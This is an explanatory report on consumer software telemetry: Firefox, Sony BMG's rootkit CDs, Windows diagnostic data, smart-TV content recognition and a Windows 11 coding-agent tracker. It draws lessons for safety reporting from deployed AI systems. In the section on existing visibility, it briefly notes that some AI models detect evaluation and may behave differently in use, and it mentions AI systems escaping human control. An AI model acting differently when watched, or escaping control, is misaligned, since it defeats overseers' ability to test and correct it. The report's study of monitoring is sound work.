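# Software that reports to its maker: what consumer telemetry suggests for safety reporting from deployed AI systems

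## What phoning home is, and why AI developers might want it

Telemetry is data that a product records about its own operation or use and sends automatically to its maker. Browsers, operating systems, televisions and cars all send it. Some of it helps programmers find the cause of a crash, and some of it shows a company which features people use or what they watch. The colloquial term "phoning home" covers both telemetry and licence checks, and people usually use it to complain that a product contacted its maker without the user being told. Users who object can often block the traffic or take the product off the network, because the reports start from a machine they control.

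AI developers would most like to receive safety signals, meaning reports that bear on harm, such as a crash, a dangerous output, an attempt at misuse, or a safeguard that somebody has switched off. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can look for these in the requests that arrive there. Customer hardware is any computer, phone, vehicle or server that the customer controls and the developer does not. To learn what happens there, the developer has to build reporting into the product. Makers of ordinary software have done that for decades, with mixed results.

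### The path of one report

The route is easiest to follow in the browser Firefox, because its maker, Mozilla, publishes a description of each stage. Suppose an operation in the browser runs slowly. A small piece of measuring code, which Mozilla calls a probe, records how long it took. Firefox stores the figure with its other probe data, and from time to time it combines the data into a message called a ping. To send the ping, the browser looks up the numerical address of Mozilla's server in the domain name system, the internet's equivalent of a telephone directory. The ping then travels over an encrypted web connection to the kind of entry point that Mozilla's engineers describe in *Guiding Principles for Data Infrastructure*. If the computer is offline, Firefox saves the ping to disk and keeps trying to send it until it is too old.

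When the ping arrives, it joins a queue. Mozilla stores a raw copy in case a later stage fails, and a decoding program unpacks the message, checks its format and removes duplicates. According to Mozilla's *Raw Ping Data*, the decoder also adds information that was not in the ping when it left the computer, including the time of arrival and an estimate of the sender's location. Staff can query the result within minutes. Mozilla deletes the more sensitive items, such as search terms, after a short period.

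A user can check only the first half of this route. The usual method is traffic capture, which records what a program sends over the network so the user can compare it with what the maker says it sends. Encryption may hide the content, but the capture still shows that a message left and where it went. It can't show the location that Mozilla attaches later or how long anyone keeps the record, so the user has to take the maker's word for both.

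Makers use such channels for four main purposes. To repair faults, they collect crash reports and error codes. For product analytics, they count what people click on and how long they stay. To enforce licences, they check a serial number or other proof of payment, and often the product will not run until the server responds. The fourth purpose is safety, which overlaps with fault repair because a software crash in a car can injure someone.

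The same reporting channel can serve all these purposes. Mozilla introduced a small program called Pingsender in Firefox 54 to send crash reports, and one version later extended it to send ordinary usage data when the browser shuts down. Mozilla's *Data documentation* also lists reports about installation, removal, malicious add-ons and requests to delete data. Mozilla does this openly, and Firefox users can switch the collection off. But sharing a channel can reduce safety reporting, because a user who blocks the channel to stop the analytics also blocks the crash reports.

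### What an AI developer can see already

The argument for monitoring AI systems in use starts from the limits of testing them before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings. A model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so passing a test does not guarantee that it will behave well after release. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Rao and colleagues found general agreement that somebody needs to monitor deployed systems, but few settled methods for doing it. The difficulties they list include keeping logs across distributed infrastructure.

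These arguments support monitoring in general, but telemetry is only one way to monitor. Rao and colleagues also count field studies and incident tracking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the relevant information into how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. A customer's complaint can provide some information about impacts and incidents even if the product sends no data back. So the case for telemetry has to rest on the information other methods miss, which depends on where the model runs.

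| Deployment | Example | What reaches the developer without added telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | A chatbot on a website | Every request and every answer |
| Client on the customer's machine | A coding tool that calls a model elsewhere | Whatever the tool puts into its requests |
| Connected device | A car that runs its own model | Contacts the device makes for other reasons, such as update checks |
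| Disconnected network | A server in a sealed facility | Nothing, unless the customer passes it on |
| Downloaded weights | A model on a stranger's computer | Nothing about use after the download |

A developer-served model runs on servers the developer controls, so every request passes through them. The service cannot work without these requests, so calling them telemetry would stretch the word. Mozilla likewise distinguishes the logs a server produces when somebody uses a service such as Firefox Sync from the telemetry the browser sends. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies which serve models from their own servers can monitor usage but have only a narrow view of what customers finally do with the output.

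A client is the program on the customer's machine that sends requests to a model elsewhere. The developer sees the text and files that the client includes in a request, but not what happens between requests. If a coding tool runs a command that deletes a folder, the developer learns of it only when a later request includes the result, and may never learn that the user had turned off the confirmation step. Developers are probably most tempted to add telemetry to clients, because the connection is already open and a few extra fields in a request add almost no overhead and are hard to notice.

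When the model itself runs on a device, its developer no longer sees even the requests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of published practice, found plenty of monitoring in the cloud and on organisations' own premises but little at the "edge", meaning on phones, vehicles and other devices away from a data centre. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how third parties might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, found that outsiders also have fewer traces to go on as a system moves from the cloud to a hybrid setup to the edge.

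A disconnected network removes the developer's remaining contacts with the user. An open-weight model removes the relationship as well, because anyone can download its parameters and run them without the developer's involvement. The developer may not know who has the model, and Tse and colleagues observe that the developer cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source.

Whether telemetry would fill these blind spots depends on its coverage, meaning the share of relevant products or events from which reports reach the maker. If half the customers block a channel, its coverage is poor, and that half may well include the people whose conduct the developer most wants to know about.

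### How users stop reports

To send a report, software has to look up its server's address, connect from the machine and reach the server through the local network, and the owner can interfere at each step. The simplest tool is the hosts file, a text file that the computer checks before it asks the domain name system for an address. If the owner adds an entry that pairs the name of the maker's server with an address that leads nowhere, the report fails before it leaves the machine. A firewall rule works one step later, by blocking connections from a particular program or to a particular address.

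Both methods require access to the machine's settings, which a television or a vacuum cleaner rarely offers. For such devices, people use network-wide name blocking, in which a router or a small computer in the house answers every device's name lookups but gives no useful answer for servers on a blocklist. The last resort is to keep the product offline, which stops every report but also disables any function that needs the network.

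Blocking a server by name fails if the program contains the server's numerical address or sends its lookups to a directory the developer picked. Such a program bypasses the hosts file and the household blocklist, and only a firewall will catch it. Blocking is harder still when the report shares a connection with something the user needs. The user of an AI coding tool can block a separate telemetry server and keep working. But if the developer puts the signal inside the request to the model, the user can block it only by giving up the model or running software that rewrites each outgoing request.

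Makers can also deliberately penalize customers for blocking the connection. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten describe how a copy-protection company might do this. The software would fetch a dated, digitally signed list of permitted versions from a server, and would play protected discs only if it had a recent list. Customers who blocked the connection would then be unable to play music they had paid for. Halderman and Felten thought this was a poor scheme. Protected discs would eventually stop playing on any computer without a connection, and on every computer if the company went bankrupt and its server disappeared. Customers would also have a new reason to remove the software.

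### Sony BMG's copy-protected discs

Three properties are useful for comparing products that phone home. Consent is what users agreed to, and in particular whether the telemetry was opt-in (off until the user turns it on) or opt-out (on until the user turns it off). Opacity is how hard it is for users and outsiders to tell what a product sends, when and why. Tamper-resistance is how well reporting withstands attempts by the machine's owner to stop or change it. The music CDs that Sony BMG sold in 2005 do badly on consent and opacity, but their record on tamper-resistance is less straightforward.

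Sony BMG, then the world's second largest record company, bought two systems to limit copying of its discs. Halderman and Felten, who analysed both at Princeton, report that more than 4.7 million discs carried XCP, made by First 4 Internet, and over 20 million carried MediaMax, made by SunnComm. California's complaint against Sony BMG, summarised in the state's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*, gives a lower total of 12.6 million, which covers only discs manufactured between January and November 2005.

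Both systems relied on a Windows feature that runs a program from a disc as soon as somebody inserts it. XCP displayed a licence agreement and, if the user accepted, installed its copy protection together with a rootkit, software that intruders use to hide their presence. The rootkit intercepted the Windows functions that list files, running programs and system settings, and removed anything whose name began with "$sys$" from the results. This hid XCP's own files, which had that prefix. MediaMax had no rootkit, but version 5 copied almost twelve megabytes of files to the computer before the licence agreement appeared, and left them there if the user declined.

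Each system came with a music player. Whenever the user inserted a protected disc, the player contacted a server to fetch a picture or an advertising banner. The request included a code for the album, so the server could log the album, the date and time, and the computer's internet address. Nobody had asked the user for permission. Mulligan and Perzanowski (2007) point out in *The Magnificence of the Disaster* that Sony BMG denied in its licence terms that the software collected any information about the user. They suspect the companies were sensitive about this because of an earlier scandal over RealJukebox, a player that had sent its maker a unique code for each customer and the names of the CDs the customer played.

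Outsiders discovered both the rootkit and the player's contact with Sony. The Finnish antivirus company F-Secure warned Sony BMG about the rootkit on 4 October 2005, and Mulligan and Perzanowski could find no sign that the company acted on the warning. On 31 October the programmer Mark Russinovich, who had found the hidden files while testing a rootkit detector, described them on his blog. One of his readers then commented that the player also contacted Sony. Russinovich checked with a free traffic-capture tool and found a request containing the number 668, presumably the disc's identifier. He published the result on 4 November in *More on Sony* (2005), which Microsoft now hosts.

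First 4 Internet replied that the communication went one way, and that the player fetched a banner and sent back nothing about the customer. This is a real disagreement about what counts as a report, and it comes up whenever a product fetches something from its maker. Russinovich answered, in *Premature Victory Declaration?* and the posts before it, that a request naming the disc is itself information, because any ordinary web server can record it. Russinovich was plainly right about that. It is less clear whether Sony BMG used the information, and Russinovich doubted that it did.

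The reports were easy to read and to stop. Edelman (2005), in *Cleaning Up Sony's Rootkit Mess*, printed the whole message, which travelled unencrypted, and diverted it to his own server with a single hosts-file entry. The software itself was harder to remove. To uninstall XCP, a customer at first had to fill in two web forms, wait for emails and install another component, which computed a signature from the computer's hardware and sent it to Sony's site, so removing a program that phoned home required sending another report. That component stayed on the machine, and Halderman and Felten showed that any web page could use it to download and run code there.

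The concealment also created a security hole. The rootkit hid any file with the right prefix, no matter who had written it, and at least two malicious programs soon used it to hide themselves. Halderman and Felten stress that an intruder without the privileges to install a rootkit could use Sony BMG's. Russinovich gave the malicious programs less weight, since many could have included their own rootkit. To him, the problem was that people cannot patch, remove or even identify software they cannot see. Both problems came from hiding software from the machine's owner, and hiding it for a safety purpose would have been no less dangerous.

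Sony BMG announced a recall in mid-November, but about two weeks later Russinovich reported that the discs were still on sale in several cities. The company also had no list of buyers. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky tried to measure how far the software had spread, using the name lookups that come before each report. He asked more than three million name servers whether they had recently looked up the addresses that the players used, and 568,200 had. In *Still More on Sony's DRM Rootkit*, Schneier thought the method was sound but the result was suspiciously high for those albums.

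Edelman had meanwhile noticed that Sony BMG could reach many of these customers through the channel it had denied. Each time somebody played an XCP disc, the player requested a banner, which was built for promotion but could also carry a warning. Sony BMG took up the idea, and when Edelman inserted a disc on 17 December, the player displayed a notice with a link to instructions for removing the software. The notice could not reach anyone who had blocked the player's connection in the meantime.

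Halderman and Felten asked why people were so much angrier about this than about the security faults they routinely forgive. Part of their answer is that nobody expects a music CD to contain software, and that the hiding and reporting were deliberate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar view when it announced a settlement in January 2007. "Consumers' computers belong to them," said its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras. Sony BMG admitted no violation but agreed to stop hiding software, provide a working uninstaller, exchange discs, and pay up to $150 for damage customers had suffered while trying to remove the programs. It also could not use the listening data it had already gathered.

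The FTC still allowed Sony BMG's future discs to send information about customers and their listening, provided that the company first explained on screen what the software would do and obtained consent. The company could make consent a condition of using the disc, as long as the packaging disclosed that condition.

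## Windows 10 and 11: telemetry that users could not fully turn off

Sony BMG hid its software and denied that it collected anything about the user. Microsoft was more open about Windows 10, which it launched in July 2015. The installation screens mentioned "diagnostic information", meaning telemetry about the system and how people use it, and offered a switch for it. But on the Home and Pro editions, neither that switch nor any other setting stopped the telemetry. Hundreds of millions of people installed Windows 10, many of them as a free upgrade, and over the next four years regulators in several countries tried to find out what it sent and whether users had agreed.

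### Four levels, and no zero for home users

Microsoft divided the data into four levels, each including everything in the level below. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Microsoft to obtain opt-in consent, enhance transparency for Windows 10 privacy settings* (2018) gives the best description of how the levels worked at first. It presents the findings of an investigation that began with one user's complaint about the default settings.

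| Level | What it added | Who could choose it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Data for selecting security updates, removing malware and running the telemetry system | Organisations with the Enterprise, Education or Server editions |
| Basic | Details of the device, its reliability, and which apps were compatible and in use | Everyone, but only after installation |
| Enhanced | How Windows and apps performed and how people used them | Everyone |
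| Full | Whatever else Microsoft needed to identify and fix problems | Everyone; this was the default |

A new user first saw a screen headed "Get going fast". A prominent blue button accepted Microsoft's "Express" settings, which included Full telemetry, and small print in the corner led to the individual switches. Turning off the switch for full diagnostic information only lowered the level to Enhanced, which the screen did not explain. To get down to Basic, the user had to finish the installation and then find a second setting elsewhere, which went no lower. Windows stores the level as a number from 0 to 3, with Basic as 1. LfD Niedersachsen's *Windows 10 Enterprise Telemetrie-Prüfung mit simulierter Nutzerinteraktion*, a test report by a German state's data protection commissioner, notes that the Home and Pro editions do not accept 0.

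By 2017, full telemetry covered browsing history, search terms, and the apps and features people used. It also covered what they typed or wrote by hand, which Microsoft processed to remove identifying details. After a crash, it could include the contents of the computer's memory, which might contain part of an open document. Microsoft's engineers could also request more data from a small sample of computers at this level if the company's privacy team approved.

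Microsoft told the Canadian office that Basic was the minimum for most users because it needed this data to keep Windows and its apps secure, up to date and running properly. This argument has some merit. If an update fails on one model of laptop, reports of the failure let Microsoft fix the update before more owners of that model install it. Households usually have no administrator who would notice the pattern and tell the company. But the argument only justifies collecting data that serves those purposes, and it was not obvious that all the data in Basic did.

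### France: was the minimum really a minimum?

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, investigated Windows 10 telemetry by carrying out seven online inspections in April and June 2016 and questioning Microsoft about its privacy statement, according to Hunton's *CNIL Serves Formal Notice to Microsoft to Comply with French Data Protection*, a law firm's summary. On 30 June it issued a formal notice giving Microsoft three months to comply with French law. CMS's *Windows 10* (2017), also from a law firm, counts six violations in the notice, including that even the "basic" installation collected too much. The CNIL made the notice public partly because more than ten million people in France used Windows. In a statement that BetaNews' *France* reproduces, it said it did not want to prohibit advertising, only to let users choose freely with proper information.

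Microsoft asked for three more months, and the CNIL closed the case in June 2017. According to the text of the closure, reproduced in Global Security Mag's *Windows 10*, Microsoft had cut the volume of data collected at the Basic level by nearly half. The CNIL accepted that Microsoft now collected only what it strictly needed to keep the system and its applications working properly. If that is right, nearly half of the data Microsoft had been collecting from the users most reluctant to share it was unnecessary. The cut probably included app usage, since Microsoft's original description of Basic listed it and the 2017 description put it under Full.

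Thurrott's *French Regulators Say Windows 10 Now Conforms to Privacy Laws*, on a site that covers Microsoft, dismissed the new setup screens as "privacy theater" because a user who turned off every switch still ended up in the base collection mode. That criticism of the screens is fair, but it understates the benefit of reducing the data collected at the Basic level, which helped people who had already chosen the lowest setting. FDPIC's *Swiss Data protection commissioner concludes Windows 10 investigation* records that Switzerland's regulator settled for clearer information during installation and direct links to the relevant parts of the privacy statement, which could not help these people because they had nothing further to switch off.

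### The Netherlands: reading the data with Microsoft's own tool

The Dutch data protection authority examined the Home and Pro editions and published its conclusions in October 2017. Its main concern was whether users knew enough to consent. Mackie (2017) reports in *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations* that Microsoft gave users no access to the telemetry, either on the device or after it had been sent. The researchers therefore had to rely partly on an internal Microsoft tool, which they had for a limited time and which did not record what Windows collected during installation and start-up. They concluded that even "technically advanced system operators" could not trace what personal data Microsoft was collecting.

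Even this partial view showed that Windows sent data Microsoft's documentation did not describe, so users who studied the documentation before choosing a telemetry level would not have known about it. The data included device identifiers, the contents of hyperlinks, the addresses of pages that led users to other pages, and when users closed browser tabs. Microsoft also tracked which news articles people read.

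The authority also objected to the default. Telemetry was set to Full unless the user changed it, and Microsoft described the data sent at that level only in general terms. *The Netherlands Finds Microsoft in Violation of Privacy Law*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, points out that the authority wanted Microsoft to obtain valid consent for the data it collected and did not ask for a way to send no data at all.

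In some cases Microsoft also disregarded a choice the user had already made. *Microsoft in de fout met data Windowsgebruikers* (2017), an article in the Dutch trade publication Computable, reports that Windows moved some users from the basic level to Full when they installed the 2017 Creators Update without actively changing the privacy settings. These users had downloaded the operating system themselves and had earlier chosen the basic level. Microsoft may not have intended this, but the effect on users is the same. If an update can undo their opt-out, they have to check it after every update, and most people won't do that.

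Microsoft replied that it had already settled similar concerns in France and Switzerland, that complying with Dutch law was a priority, and that some of the findings were inaccurate. Mackie thought Microsoft's point-by-point rebuttal mostly confirmed the findings. For instance, Microsoft agreed that it collected data on browsing in its Edge browser from anyone who pressed "Accept".

Microsoft's reply also addressed the lack of a fixed list of the data it collects. According to gHacks' *Microsoft butts heads with Dutch DPA over Windows 10 Privacy*, Microsoft argued that its engineers need telemetry to investigate problems, so the data they collect changes over time. No maker of a diagnostic system can list in advance every measurement that a future fault will require, and an AI developer looking for new kinds of misuse would be in the same position. But a user who accepts an open-ended list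 at installation has not agreed to anything definite. Microsoft later partly addressed this problem by telling the Canadian office that its engineers' extra requests would stay within categories it had published, and that it would obtain new consent before going beyond them. That seems about the best a maker can do, provided the categories are narrow enough to show users what may be collected.

The Dutch authority checked again in 2019. It told IT Pro (*Dutch data regulator warns Windows 10 still breaches user privacy*) that Microsoft had kept its agreements and that the changes were real improvements. The check also found that Microsoft was remotely collecting other data from Home and Pro users, possibly unlawfully. BetaNews' *Microsoft faces another European investigation over Windows 10 privacy concerns* reported that the authority did not publish the details and called for an investigation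 by the Irish regulator, which leads on Microsoft for the European Union. Three years of regulatory attention had fixed the problems the regulators named, but they still lacked a settled picture of what Windows sent.

### Canada: what people expect of an operating system

The Canadian office worked alongside the Dutch authority and published its findings in June 2018. By then the Creators Update had removed the Express button and the Enhanced level, leaving users to choose between Basic and Full, with Full still the default. The office objected to that default. It reasoned that people pay for an operating system and have to do everything else on the computer through it, including searching for information about an illness or visiting a dating site for their religion. They would therefore expect it to collect, by default, only what it needs to run. Microsoft had itself said that Basic was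 enough to fix errors and keep Windows secure, so the office argued that it should ask before collecting more.

Its staff also found a setting that did not work. If a user agreed to use Cortana, the voice assistant, and then turned off speech recognition on a later screen, Windows would still show speech collection as on after installation. Microsoft reproduced the fault but had not found the cause when the office reported. It promised a repair and said it would delete the speech data of affected Canadians who had not agreed to its collection. This kind of failure is easy to overlook because the user sees the right choice on the screen where they made it.

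The office was also uneasy that Microsoft used the same diagnostic data to suggest products and services, which the office regarded as targeted marketing. The setting that allowed this, "Tailored experiences", was on by default. Microsoft said that a lawyer or paralegal checked that it did not use sensitive characteristics to choose the suggestions, but at first it had no written procedure to show. Microsoft's *Windows diagnostic data* still lists personalised tips, ads and recommendations among the uses when that setting is on. A company weakens its case for collecting data for security if its marketing department can also use the data.

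Microsoft cooperated throughout and agreed to change the installation for Canada by the end of 2018, as it already had for most of Europe. Each of seven privacy settings would get its own page with nothing preselected, so users would have to opt in to the Full level. In April 2018 Microsoft had also introduced the Diagnostic Data Viewer, which shows users the diagnostic data from their own computer, and a way to delete that data. The viewer was the most direct answer to the Dutch complaint because it let anyone see some version of what the engineers saw. Users still have to rely on Microsoft to show everything, so the viewer works best together with a traffic capture.

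### The edition that could go lower

The Dutch government used both methods a year later. About 300,000 of its employees worked with Windows 10 Enterprise, which accepts the Security level. *DPIA Windows 10 Enterprise v.1809 and preview v. 1903* (Nas and Terra, 2019), written for the Ministry of Justice and Security, assessed what this edition sent. A government test lab acted out four scripted scenarios that imitated an ordinary official's working day. It used the viewer and Fiddler, a traffic-capture program, to record the outgoing traffic during each scenario and for three days afterwards.

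At the Security level, the lab saw very little data and none from the content of files or emails. The data included unique identifiers, which let Microsoft connect one person's actions over time, so Nas and Terra still classed it as personal data. They found four remaining low risks, including long storage and the lack of any real audit. They advised government bodies to use the Security level or block all telemetry traffic, and to turn off Timeline, a feature that copies a record of the user's activities to Microsoft's cloud.

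This verdict did not cover Basic and Full, the levels that home users had. They left both out of the assessment because Microsoft's documentation showed that it could collect confidential or sensitive data at those levels. Microsoft told them that it gathered about 1,200 types of event across Windows 10 for some ten engineering teams, and engineers could add new types without notifying users. The technical documentation gave specific purposes for collecting the data, but the contract allowed sixteen broad ones, including personalised advertising.

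Until May 2019, an organisation that chose the Security level lost the use of Windows Update for Business, a service for managing updates. Version 1903 removed that condition. So although Microsoft claims that updates require telemetry, at least part of the link was a product decision that it could reverse when large customers objected. Microsoft could reply that those customers employ people to watch for failed updates, while households do not. That would justify recommending Basic to a household, but it's harder to see why it would justify refusing the lower level to someone who wants it and accepts the risk.

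Bargaining power seems to explain more. In 2017 Microsoft launched an edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government that it had developed with a state technology company. *Coding agent and developer tool records in Windows 11 diagnostic data* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, says the plan was to let the government manage all telemetry and updates. Home users had no comparable way to negotiate.

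Microsoft has since renamed the Basic level "required" and the Full level "optional". Its *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* now states that a device is just as secure when it sends only required data, and that Microsoft collects some kinds of optional data from only a small percentage of devices. Sampling works because a common fault will show up even in a small share of computers. A developer that wanted to learn about rare and dangerous uses of an AI system could not rely on sampling, because the one machine that mattered would probably be outside the sample.

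### Blocking tools, and an antivirus program that removed the blocks

Many home users tried to reduce telemetry below the minimum. Some installed programs that change dozens of Windows settings at once. Others blocked Microsoft's telemetry servers in the hosts file.

The people who write such tools decide for their users what counts as telemetry. Safer-Networking's *Windows CoPilot* explains that Anti-Beacon turns off Copilot, the AI assistant in Windows, because Copilot sends prompts to Microsoft. By Nas and Terra's definitions, those prompts are functional data, not diagnostic data, and a tool that ignores the distinction can remove features the user wanted. Such tools can also miss some data. Shilov's *Windows 11 Sends Tremendous Amount of User Data to Third Parties* relays a warning from the YouTube channel The PC Security Channel that Windows 11 still sends certain data after third-party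 tools have disabled telemetry.

In the summer of 2020, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows 10, began to flag hosts files that blocked Microsoft's telemetry servers as a severe threat, labelled "SettingsModifier:Win32/HostsFileHijack". Lawrence Abrams described the change on the news site BleepingComputer in early August. If the user accepted the proposed repair, Defender replaced the file with the Windows default, which deleted the telemetry blocks and every other entry the user had made. The user could tell Defender to allow the threat instead, but then it would also ignore later changes to the file, including malicious ones.

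Antivirus programs have good reason to watch the hosts file. Malware can use it to cut a computer off from security updates, or to send someone who types their bank's address to a copy of the bank's site. Defender can't easily determine from the file whether the owner or an intruder wrote a given line. An intruder might also want to block telemetry, since Microsoft uses some of it to detect malware.

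Still, an entry that maps a telemetry server to a dead address cannot send anyone to a fake bank website. Many owners had written such entries on purpose, and the Dutch government's advisers had recommended blocking the same traffic a year earlier. A warning was reasonable, but the repair was much broader than necessary. Defender could have shown users the suspicious lines and asked about each one. Instead, it made users choose between losing all those lines and giving up protection for the whole file.

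Whether or not Microsoft intended it, the change made its telemetry harder to tamper with. Defender, which people trust to act against intruders, was often reversing changes made by the computer's owner. Users with some skill could still block the servers at the router, which Defender doesn't control. Those who lost control had mainly followed a simple guide to editing the hosts file and then clicked the recommended button. If an AI developer protected its safety reports in a similar way, reports from ordinary users would probably become more reliable, but a determined misuser would probably still get around the protection.

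### The 2026 discovery of a list of coding agents

In November 2026 the security researcher Xusheng Li found that a component of Windows 11 records which AI coding agents have run on a computer. Coding agents are programs that write and edit software on a user's instructions. *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (Li, 2026) describes how Li asked an AI system to search recent Windows files for undocumented functions. One file, MissionControlAggregator.dll, contained program names such as codex.exe, claude.exe, copilot.exe and cursor.exe, and Li had the AI trace what the file did with them. AI tools now let one person with a spare computer do a good part of the work of learning what Windows collects, for which a national regulator had needed Microsoft's help nine years earlier.

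The component compares its list of file names with events that Windows already generates when programs start or when someone uses them, so it doesn't scan the computer itself. It has four yes-or-no bits for agents that run from the command line, five for agents with their own windows, and twelve for broader categories of programming tool. When a name matches, the component sets the corresponding bit. It later puts the bits into a diagnostic report, about once a day according to *Windows 11 meldet Starts von Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), which summarizes Li's work. Li found no prompts or source code in the report. The original events also include running times and counts of interactions, which the component appears to discard.

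Li tested this on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Li copied cmd.exe, the ordinary Windows command line, renamed the copy codex.exe and ran it. Windows recorded Codex. Antipov (2026), in *Битва за кошельки программистов. В Windows 11 обнаружили новый механизм телеметрии*, gives the value in the resulting report as 4, which is the third bit in binary notation, and Codex is third on the list of command-line agents. The test confirms that the mechanism works and also shows how little it proves about any one user. For the command-line agents a matching file name is enough. By the same logic, a real agent under another name should escape notice. (For some of the older programming tools, such as Python, the component checks the publisher as well.)

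The feature was already on when Li examined the virtual machine. Microsoft had enabled it remotely as an experiment. It was off on a machine set up from the public installation file, so Li did not claim that it runs on every Windows 11 computer. The report was labeled as optional data, which Li found was on by default in a clean installation of Windows 11 Home with the region set to the United States. A user who leaves that default alone on the first day can therefore later become part of an experiment that did not exist at the time.

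Li found the report in the queue where Windows holds data before sending it, but did not capture it leaving the machine. Li's post therefore goes slightly beyond the evidence when it describes the data as going to Microsoft, though Windows probably does send what it puts in that queue, and nothing suggests that this report would be an exception. Li also did not test whether the component keeps counting locally after the user turns optional data off. All the results on coding agents came from one machine, and as of 17 November, when Cornelißen wrote, no other expert had confirmed them.

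Microsoft had not commented either. Its documentation already said that optional data covers which programs people launch and how long those programs run, so the collection falls within a category it had disclosed. But nobody outside Microsoft knew that it had singled out coding agents, most of them made by competitors of its own GitHub Copilot. Cornelißen guesses that Microsoft wants to measure the agents' market share, which fits the design, since a count of agents would do little to help repair a fault.

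When a company doesn't explain what its software is doing, people assume the worst, sometimes wrongly. TechRadar's *Is Windows 11 spying on you via a new background process?* describes alarm over another Windows 11 process, which turned out to be neither new nor secretly sending data. The alarm ended when a Microsoft executive explained that the process sends data back only if the user wants it to. The Diagnostic Data Viewer might have settled part of the question about the coding agents, but as of 22 November nobody had publicly checked whether the records appear in it.

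A user who objects can turn off optional data, and the report's label suggests that Windows should then stop queuing the report. The anoni.net article points to a related item that Home and Pro users can't refuse. Microsoft's published list of required data includes an event that groups people by the apps they use, and the only group it currently reports is "IsDeveloper". Microsoft has not explained how it decides who is a developer, or whether it uses the list of coding agents to do so.

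## Smart televisions and a robot vacuum: devices that users disconnected

A television is harder to inspect than a Windows PC, but its owner gives up less by taking it offline. A PC loses most of its uses without the internet, while a television still shows whatever arrives from an antenna, a cable box or a games console. Owners have a reason to consider disconnecting, because all the major makers have sold sets that identify what is on the screen and report it.

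### How a television recognises a programme

The technique, automatic content recognition (ACR), resembles Shazam, the phone app that names a song from a few seconds of sound. The television samples the picture, the sound or both at short intervals and turns the samples into a fingerprint, a compact code that depends on the content. It sends the fingerprint to a server, which compares it with a library of fingerprints from known films, advertisements and live broadcasts. If the server finds a match, the company learns what the set was showing and when. It can use this to recommend programmes, measure audiences and sort viewers into groups for advertisers.

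Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, compared the makers' documentation with the traffic from an LG and a Samsung television. LG's documents mention taking a sample every 10 milliseconds, and Samsung's mention taking one every 500 milliseconds. But the LG set contacted its server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set about once a minute, so both apparently store their samples and send the fingerprints in batches.

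Makers stress that a fingerprint is not a picture. The Verge, a technology news site, put 17 questions to 11 companies in November 2026, and the anoni.net community summarised the replies in *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026). Samsung denied that its televisions capture or store "screenshots, screen recordings, or video recordings". LG said that it fingerprints only the sound. But Samsung's privacy policy for Taiwan says the set transfers "video snippets or TV tuner information" to work out what people watched. Samsung may mean fingerprints by "snippets", or the practice may differ between countries. Whether a set sends video or fingerprints matters less for the viewer's privacy than it seems, because fingerprints are meant to let the server identify the programme.

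### Vizio's "Smart Interactivity"

The FTC's first case of this kind was against the American maker Vizio. The FTC and New Jersey settled it in February 2017. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of the complaint, Vizio and an affiliated company had installed ACR on about 11 million televisions, starting in February 2014. The software was on by default and captured second-by-second information about whatever the set displayed, including video from cable boxes, DVD players, antennas and other companies' streaming devices. Vizio sold the information to third parties, who used it for purposes such as targeting viewers with advertisements on their other devices.

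The setting that controlled this collection was called "Smart Interactivity". Its description said that it "enables program offers and suggestions". The FTC alleged that the description did not mention viewing data, and added in a later guidance post that the feature never provided those offers and suggestions. A careful Windows user could at least guess what Microsoft's vague phrase "diagnostic information" meant, but a Vizio owner who read the description of "Smart Interactivity" would have learned nothing about the collection it controlled.

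Vizio agreed to pay $1.5 million to the FTC and $1 million to New Jersey, which suspended $300,000 of its share. The net $2.2 million comes to 20 cents per television, which probably did little to deter a company that had been selling the data for years. The rest of the order was stricter, requiring Vizio to disclose the collection prominently, obtain express consent before collecting or sharing viewing data, and set up a privacy programme. Vizio also had to delete what it had gathered up to March 2016, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Vizio Smart TVs Fail FTC Privacy Test*, another law firm's summary. The FTC's acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, pointed out that the commission was treating an individual's viewing as "sensitive information" for the first time, as Morning Consult's *Vizio Settles With FTC in Precedent-Setting Smart TV Privacy Lawsuit* (2017) reports.

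### The Texas suits

Almost nine years later, on 15 December 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued five larger makers, Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL, over much the same complaint. The suits were brought under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and allege that the companies record viewing without users' knowledge or consent, according to The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices*. MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy* quotes the complaint against Sony, which also covers games consoles and Blu-ray players connected to the set. Paxton said the software can take a screenshot every 500 milliseconds, according to TechSpot. Samsung's documents give the same sampling rate, but the television may not send each sample out of the house as a screenshot.

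Paxton gave the companies 30 days to stop collecting data (Bloomberg Government, *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases*, 2025). Samsung was the first to reach an agreement. On 26 February, it agreed to collect no ACR data from Texans without their express consent and to update its televisions with new disclosures and consent screens (Zuberi, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*, 2026). LG settled in May and promised informed consent, a pop-up notice and "a clear and simple way to opt out". The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending on 11 May, and the anoni.net community found no later news when it looked again in November. Texas has not said whether televisions elsewhere will get the same screens.

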